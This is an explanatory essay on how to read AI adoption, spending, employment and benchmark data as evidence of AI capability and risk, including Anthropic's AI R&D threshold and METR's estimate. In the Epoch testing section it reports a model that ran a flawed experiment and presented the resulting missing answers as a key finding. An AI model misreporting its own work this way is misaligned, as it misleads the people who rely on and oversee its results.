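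Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten Census respondents didn't know whether their business used AI, but even if all of those businesses did, the unweighted rate would have been below 30%. Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions on AI. The results could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether AI users were more likely or less likely to reply than other businesses.

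The Census rate is the better estimate of how many businesses use AI, and the executive survey is closer to an upper limit on how many workers have access to it at work. Neither measures *depth of use*, meaning how much of a firm's work is done with AI. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Allen also reports a November 2025 survey of American workers, in which 41% used generative AI at work but only 12% used it daily.

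AI rarely replaced much work at the firms that used it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. So at most 34% had replaced any tasks with AI, and 71% of the firms that had done so had replaced only a small number. AI had therefore replaced more than a few tasks at no more than about 10% of AI-using firms, or 2% of all firms, in the winter of 2025–26.

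### Buying AI and putting it to use

Companies often buy a technology long before they use it much. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) measured this *assimilation gap*, as they called it, by comparing how many firms had acquired a technology by each date with how many had deployed it. The gap was moderate for relational databases but very large for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which were meant to automate parts of programming. Sales figures alone would have greatly overstated how widely programmers used CASE tools.

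Fichman and Kemerer argued that a large gap is more likely when a product has increasing returns to adoption and when firms may need a lot of new knowledge before they can use it. Increasing returns mean that the product becomes more valuable as more people use it, which encourages firms to buy early. The gap is probably smaller for chatbots than for agents, because anyone can open a chatbot and agents take more preparation.

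Some programmers never use AI tools even when they are free to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that gave its developers AI coding tools with no limit on use. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 (20%) never used the two tools the company tracked. That figure overstates non-use, because the data begin in January 2024 and some of the 113 probably left before the tools became common. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

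Microsoft sells AI both by the licence and by the amount customers use. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers paying for metered use grew by more than 75% in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Metered use is better evidence of deployment than licences, because customers pay only for what they use. However, Microsoft was preparing to turn on metered billing by default for some services, which could raise this number even if nobody used AI more.

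### What happened when a company ordered twice the output

Some companies now require employees to use AI. Shopify made it "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt its AI tools, as He and colleagues note. These requirements make the number of users a poor measure of usefulness, because an employee can comply by asking a chatbot one pointless question. If managers set targets for token use, an employee can meet them by giving an agent the same task twice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

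The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output instead. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by *pull requests*. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

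The order itself seems to have had little direct effect, since output changed only slightly when the company announced the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. He and colleagues compared developers within the same month and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the doubling affected everyone at once and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. AI therefore multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

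Developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The larger size is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI can write 61 lines for a task a person would have done in 35. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

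Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of pull requests they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The company relied more on automated review. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

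Spending rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, increased about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests increased about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose from about $1.60 to $19. Part of this increase came from developers switching from the other tool, Cursor, whose cost these figures exclude. Even so, measuring AI's contribution by spending would greatly overestimate its growth.

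### From more code to more software

A pull request is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

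| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimated that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. A simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, which are assumed here, shows what 0.25 implies:

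*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If code and review both start at 1 and code doubles, output rises by only 21%. With 2.8 times as much code it rises by 24%, and with unlimited code by 26%. A large improvement in AI's ability to write code could therefore barely show in the number of releases until AI or more staff also speeds up review.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. On four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study excludes software that companies build for themselves, where some of the most valuable gains could be.

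Coding activity increased as AI improved. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added agents that worked alongside them, and 180% with agents that worked alone. Activity is therefore a better guide to capability than the Census rate, though it greatly overstates the increase in finished software. Both studies of programmers appeared before GPT-6 Astra came out.

### When adoption figures understate what AI can do

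Some employees use AI without telling their employers. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of such use, though Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, employees were using AI that the firm hadn't adopted. The firms reported this use themselves, so the figures exclude any secret use.

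Old systems can also limit what a capable tool achieves. At the company that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in code projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Developers had the same tools for both, though the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. A company with only old code could easily conclude that AI was bad at programming.

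Laws and security rules can keep adoption low however good AI becomes. In radiology, payment rules limit what AI can do alone, and a bank that forbids staff to send customer records to outside services may report no use of AI. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work. Continued use by people who are free to stop is better evidence that it can, particularly if they pay for it themselves.

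The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | What it shows | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting any use | How widely AI has spread among firms | Trivial use counts as much as heavy use, and wording changes the answer |
| Share of workers at firms using AI | How many people may have access to AI | Counts every employee of a firm where only a few use it |
| Paid licences | What firms have bought | Expectations and discounts inflate it |
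| Active users | How many people use AI | Orders from managers inflate it, and secret use is missing |
| Spending | What firms pay for AI | Prices and billing rules change it |
| Hours or tokens | How heavily people use AI | Failed attempts and usage targets inflate it |
| Share of tasks done with AI | How much of the work involves AI | Easy tasks count as much as hard ones |
| Activity, such as pull requests | How much intermediate work people produce | More work may not be more useful |
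| Finished output, such as releases | How much work reaches customers | Slow human steps hide gains, and quality is missing |
| Processes running without a person | What firms trust AI to do alone | Law, security and old systems keep it low, while unreported human checks inflate it |

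## Do falling employment figures show that AI can do the work?

In a large sample of US payroll records, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs where AI can help most fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while the number in other jobs grew by about 10%. AI may have taken over some of their work. But employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, or because interest rates rose and they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

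### How economists look for AI's effect

Payroll records don't show which jobs disappeared because of AI, so economists start by ranking occupations by *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. In a widely used set of scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts fully if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that saving would need extra software built around the model. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully, four count half and two are tasks AI can't help with, would score (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

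Economists compare employment or job advertisements in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after a date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the more exposed occupations did worse afterwards, AI is a possible cause.

A high score doesn't mean that AI can do the job. If AI halved the time needed for every task in an occupation, the occupation would score 1, but people would still have to work half the hours. An occupation's score is also the same at every firm, regardless of how much the firm uses AI.

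### Two firms with the same decline

Suppose two insurers each receive 1,000 claims and employ 100 clerks, who can each process ten claims a day. Five clerks leave each insurer every quarter. At the start of the first quarter, a software company announces an AI agent that can do the work of ten clerks, and it delivers the agent at the start of the third. The eager insurer stops replacing departing clerks when it hears the announcement, and the cautious insurer stops when the agent arrives. Each starts hiring again once it is down to 90 clerks.

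| End of | Cautious insurer: clerks | Claims processed a day | Eager insurer: clerks | Claims processed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 1,000 | 95 | 950 |
| Second quarter | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Third quarter | 95 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Fourth quarter | 90 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 |

An economist who compared only the start and end of the year would see the same 10% fall at both insurers. But the eager insurer lost its ten clerks before the agent had processed any claims, so its employment falls earlier and unprocessed claims pile up. If the agent turned out not to work, the eager insurer would have to hire ten clerks, while the cautious one would never have shrunk.

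A fall in employment before an AI agent arrives doesn't prove that the company cut staff in anticipation of it. An insurer that is losing customers also cuts staff before the agent arrives, but it has no backlog because fewer claims are coming in.

Comparisons of employment before and after ChatGPT's release are especially likely to reflect what managers expected from AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, point out that language models were improving steadily before and after November 2022. ChatGPT suddenly changed what the public knew about AI, and therefore what managers expected from it, much more than it changed what AI could do.

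Rost and Stephany report that 43% of large firms in Germany's information economy expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years. But expectations don't always change decisions. When Brüll and colleagues raised German tax advisers' estimates of what software could do, the advisers' hiring plans did not clearly change.

### The 19% gap for young workers

The figures for young Americans come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms over time, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with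 the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs than those in the least exposed jobs. This pattern could arise whether AI was already doing the work or employers only expected it to, because leaving vacancies unfilled avoids severance pay in either case.

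Young workers' job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to automate tasks rather than to get help with them. Interest rates alone don't easily explain this. But the pattern doesn't show whether AI was already doing the work or employers only expected it to, because managers would expect AI to take over first in the jobs where people already use it to automate tasks.

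Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, and several of their own checks weaken the evidence that AI reduced employment. When they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference between the groups most and least exposed to AI fell from 18% to 9%. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so a general slump in hiring graduates would look much like an effect of AI. But AI may also be causing such a slump, since it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

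The gap is also much smaller in a national survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, compared with 13 points less in ADP's records. The 2-point difference could be due to chance. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services (21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records) and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The 19% is therefore a better guide to white-collar firms than to the whole economy.

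French employers have also hired fewer young people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported for the Banque de France in October 2026 (*Generative AI*) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. The fall amounts to about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. Comparing the hiring of young people at the two kinds of firm would be more useful, because if it fell just as much at firms that hardly use AI, replacement by AI could not be the main reason.

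### A decline that began before ChatGPT

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their paper in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline in employment, Fortune (2026) reported. The best evidence for causes other than AI is that jobs exposed to AI began to deteriorate in early 2022.

Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. This risk was typically 20% to 80% lower in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. The gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After ChatGPT came out, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off.

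Very few employers can have cut office jobs because of language models in early 2022, when this decline began, so its start fits neither substitution nor anticipation. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring. A tax change also made companies spread their deductions for software developers' pay over five years. Frank and colleagues can't say how much each of these contributed to the decline.

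When interest rates were left out of the analysis, AI exposure appeared to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. That effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that technical hiring at large firms began falling in March 2022, ten months before GitHub launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% over three years. They estimate that the wider downturn accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

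But the downturn can't easily explain why the gap for young workers kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of the fall undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. By their main measure, the gap also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference, but their adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

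Frank and colleagues argue that anticipation of AI should have kept raising unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but the risk did not keep rising. This is good evidence against a wave of early dismissals but much weaker evidence against hiring freezes, because new graduates who can't find a first job often can't claim unemployment benefits.

Frank and colleagues therefore also analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of highly exposed first jobs than earlier classes, and that decline also began before ChatGPT. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broad slump. But the job records end in December 2024, before most companies could use agents.

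### Do share prices measure what agents can do?

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used share prices to estimate which companies agents would affect. They measured agent use with records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. For each listed company, they then used 26 weeks of share prices to estimate an *agentic beta*:

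*weekly share return = constant + agentic beta × growth in agent use + market beta × market return + unexplained part*

In weeks when agent use grows quickly, shares in a company with a high agentic beta tend to do better than expected from the wider market's movements. Across 1,784 companies, Borri and colleagues found that a beta one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months.

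A company's hiring plans can affect its share price, so the betas might partly reflect hiring freezes that investors already expected. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's beta at its value just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, on 29 September 2025. In the months before the release, job advertisements did not differ significantly between companies with high and low betas. Over the six months after it, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements.

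However, investors buy shares for future profits, so the beta measures what they believe agents will do for a company. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that the betas combine "information and beliefs". Using a release date doesn't separate the two, because a better agent changes what companies can do and what their managers expect on the same day. As a check, the researchers showed that companies with higher betas later mentioned AI agents more often in filings and earnings calls, but executives also talk about AI they only plan to use.

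Some of the detailed results fit anticipation better than substitution:

- Advertisements for production, transport and warehouse jobs fell about as much as those for office jobs. A software agent can't load a truck, but a company that expects AI to save it money may hold back hiring everywhere.
- Advertisements did not fall clearly more in occupations with high exposure scores.
- At technology and telecom companies, where staff probably use agents most, the estimated effect was small and not statistically significant.
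- The effect was largest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and had shrunk to about 5.4% by June. Agent use on OpenRouter grew 13-fold between those months, so if agents were replacing workers, the effect should probably have grown.

These estimates are imprecise, and the fall from 7.6% to 5.4% could be chance. A beta from September 2025 may also have become a poor guide to which companies used agents by the following June. Betas based on the use of leading proprietary models predicted fewer advertisements, while betas based on openly available models, which are usually weaker, did not predict the number of advertisements. This result fits real capability better, but the leading models also get most of the attention from investors and managers, so it could reflect expectations too.

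### Firms that got the same tool at different times

To separate the effects of using AI from the effects of expectations about it, researchers need firms that heard the same news about AI but started using it at different times, for reasons unrelated to hiring. Raymond and Dillon came closest, studying 5,414 multinational firms that already paid for GitHub's system for managing code. GitHub reviewed each customer's contract on a date set before Copilot's launch in January 2023. Buying new software is easier during a review, when the firm's lawyers, security staff and budget holders are already involved, so firms with earlier reviews tended to get Copilot earlier.

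A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Only about one firm in five had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced technical hiring at those firms by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. Departures did not rise. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change.

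Interest rates and general excitement about AI can't explain this difference, because firms with reviews in February faced the same rates and the same news as firms with reviews in October. Reviews before Copilot's launch didn't affect technical hiring, and reviews after it didn't affect hiring in jobs such as accounting.

Buying a tool can still raise expectations, however. A manager who has just paid for 1,000 licences may leave junior posts empty because the software *ought* to make up for them. Raymond and Dillon measured licences and hiring, but not how much software the firms produced. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

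Productivity gains that firms have already realised could plausibly account for a fall of this size. The average firm had about 1,000 technical employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter would add up to about 6% of that staff over a year. If Copilot made the whole technical staff 6% more productive, the firm could produce as much as before without those hires. A large fall in junior hiring therefore doesn't require an AI that can do a junior engineer's whole job.

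The clearest evidence that AI is replacing workers would be hiring that falls only after firms start using a tool, while output holds up with fewer people. If firms were instead cutting hiring because they expected AI to do the work, hiring would fall before they used the tool, or fall just as much at firms that never used it, and it would recover where the tool disappointed. The timing in Raymond and Dillon's results fits replacement, but none of these studies tracks output at the same firms or follows firms whose tools failed. Their employment data also end in June 2025, so they can't show how agents have affected employment since then.

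Companies buy agents through contracts with regular reviews too, so researchers could repeat the comparison with newer AI. They would need to add a measure of finished work, such as software releases or claims processed, and check whether firms that cancel their agents start hiring juniors again.

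## How should these signals change estimates of AI capability and risk?

News that a company has cut jobs because of AI should usually raise a reader's estimate of what AI can do, but only a little. Companies announce such cuts both when AI can do the work and when it can't, so the size of the change should depend on how much more often they do so when it can. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Readers can work out this ratio for any *risk signal*, meaning an observation that people use to judge how capable AI is and how near or large its dangers are.

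### One announcement, ten announcements and an audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can do a support job as well as the people who do it now. The observer also thinks that if AI can do the job, there is a 30% chance that a company would announce job cuts that it attributes to AI. If AI can't, the chance is still 20%, because managers may be mistaken, short of money or copying a competitor. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5.

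To update the estimate, the observer turns it into odds and multiplies:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a chance of 27% (0.375 ÷ 1.375). The table applies the same rule to other evidence, starting from 20% each time.

| What the observer learns | Probability if AI can do the job | Probability if it can't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
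|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces an AI-attributed cut | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The company announces no such cut | 70% | 80% | 0.875 | 18% |
| Auditors confirm that AI did the work for a year at unchanged quality | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Ten companies independently announce cuts | – | – | about 58 | 94% |
| Ten companies announce cuts that all echo one forecast | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |

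The combined likelihood ratio for ten announcements is 1.5¹⁰ only if each company reached its own conclusion. If all ten repeat one consulting firm's forecast, the other nine add no evidence. Real announcements fall between these two cases. If only two of the ten companies had tested AI and the rest had copied them, the combined ratio would be about 1.5², or 2.25, and the estimate would rise to 36%.

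The 30% and 20% can also change. During 2026, some companies became reluctant to attribute job cuts to AI. If companies that had replaced people with AI stopped saying so, while companies short of money kept blaming AI, the ratio could fall below 1, and an announcement would be slight evidence that AI couldn't do the job.

Even a correct estimate of AI's capability in a support job is little evidence of whether it can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon. Risk also depends on more than capability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

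### When business news makes AI look too strong

An observer who mistakes ten repetitions of one report for ten independent reports ends up with an estimate of 94% instead of 27%. This mistake is easy to make because people can cite forecasts and layoffs as support for each other. In November 2025, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to track AI job losses and cited a projection that AI would drive unemployment up by as much as 20% in five years, ESG Dive reported. A chief executive could cite such a projection to explain a layoff, and a politician could then cite the layoff as proof that the projection was coming true.

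Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he could measure. Todd thinks revenue is more likely to understate AI's value than to overstate it, because competition from open-source models keeps prices down.

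Revenue is better evidence than announcements, since customers have to pay. But spending can grow much faster than useful output, as it did at the software company that doubled its pull requests. Total revenue growth can also accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd put OpenAI's growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. Suppose one company with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold every year and another with revenue of 1 grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

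False alarms can also make people too skeptical later, when companies start restoring jobs. If the observer at 94% discovers that the ten announcements all echoed one forecast, the estimate should go back to 27%, still above the initial 20%. People who feel misled may go much lower and dismiss warnings that never depended on layoffs. A bank that takes back 45 workers has shown that it misjudged its voice bot or its call volumes, but that is no reason to doubt a warning based on what a different model did in a security test.

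### When slow firms make AI look too weak

The finding that nine in ten firms see no effect of AI on employment can be falsely reassuring. Suppose AI became fully able to do a job at every firm on 1 January, and each year one in ten of the remaining firms reorganised around it. A survey at the end of the first year would still find 90% of firms reporting no effect, and two years later the figure would be 73%. Surveying thousands more firms wouldn't show whether AI could already do the job, because the uncertainty is about how quickly firms reorganise.

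According to Signal/Noise's *Paid on Acceptance*, Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said on television in mid-2026 that businesses were furious at paying for tokens without getting value from them. Palantir competes for the same budgets, so Karp had an interest in making the complaint. He could still be right, since a firm can adopt a capable model without benefiting from it. The newsletter also reports that the best score on a test of real freelance projects reached 16% that week, up from 2.5% eight months earlier.

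Adoption statistics can mislead in the same direction. Apollo published its chart of falling AI use at large businesses in September 2025, the month Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent.

### Testing AI on real work

Tests that give AI real work have much higher likelihood ratios than layoffs, if the graders apply an employer's standard. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

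In November Epoch tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models. Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard for employees, although those two led Epoch's index of general capability.

Some of the October failures would be hard for a busy manager to notice. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

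A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements. The share of finished tasks can also rise suddenly as scores improve. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model would complete about one task in 75. At 85% it would complete one in five, at 95% three in five, and at 99% nine in ten. Real requirements differ in difficulty, so the rise may be less sharp, but an employer who counts only finished tasks could see almost no progress for a long time before a rapid rise.

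Epoch's average score probably understates how much of Epoch's own work AI can do. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful, but it also leaves the clearest success out of the score. Epoch is also a single research organisation, and its tasks have little in common with work such as processing insurance claims.

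The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. It contains 240 real freelance projects, for which clients had paid $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compare AI's version of each project with the professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

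Better tools account for some of that increase. The Decoder describes a set-up with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticises the work so that the first can revise it. An ordinary company might not provide any of this. But Anthropic has released newer models than Fable 5, so 15.8% is probably too low for late 2026. The freelance projects also lean towards design, video and 3D modelling, and they come with written briefs, which many office tasks lack.

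Tests of professional work differ in where their tasks come from and which fields they cover. According to a comparison by Epoch AI, the Remote Labor Index uses real projects, while experts devised the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) criticises tests that select fields by their share of the economy. GDPx favours fields where the most advanced models are worth the most, and it leaves out government and real estate. Which fields a test should cover depends on the question. Someone estimating job losses would want government and real estate included. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, GDPx's tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI research are more relevant than a test of typical office work.

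Even a model that passed every test of this kind might not be able to do a whole job. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that most jobs involve much more than such tasks.

Comparing people who work with and without AI would avoid that problem, but such experiments are getting harder to run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in early 2026 that many software developers refused to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI. The refusals probably made the measured speed-up too small, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away (METR, 2026). The refusals are also some evidence that AI helps, because these developers could have worked without it.

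Asking people how much faster they work is cheaper but less accurate. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says that respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving but also becoming harder to measure.

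### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

In November 2026 Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had met one of its safety thresholds, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. Faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave people less time to prepare for them.

Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* AI to improve as much in one year as it would have in two without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a securities filing on 10 November based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did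 not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

METR had just published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic had been improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results. The figures below are METR's, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

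| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of Anthropic's progress | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth of the index for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

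METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The index doesn't show whether Anthropic had already reached a doubling, because the confidence interval extends well above and below 2. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

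Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

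Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra also argues that doubling progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. AI improves through greater computing power and better methods. If each had contributed one unit of growth a year, and computing power still contributed one, methods would have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. Cotra's own range is a two- to threefold increase.

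Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the *square* of the improvement in methods, or roughly four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. That is close to Cotra's estimate but does not support it very strongly, because METR doubts such answers. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

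If Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic has already gained far more from AI than executives report in surveys. Few other companies could match this soon, because Anthropic has unreleased models and can devote far more computing power to them. The analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are included. Outsiders who track released products or job advertisements will therefore notice it late.

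### Should anyone act on a forecast?

Companies that cut jobs early and developers that take precautions early both act on expected capability. But evidence far too weak to justify a layoff can be strong enough to justify a precaution, because the consequences of being wrong are very different. In the earlier two-year example, dismissing a worker early lost money even if AI was certain to take over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution costs 1 and would prevent half of a possible harm of 100. It is worth taking once the chance of the harm exceeds 2%, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.

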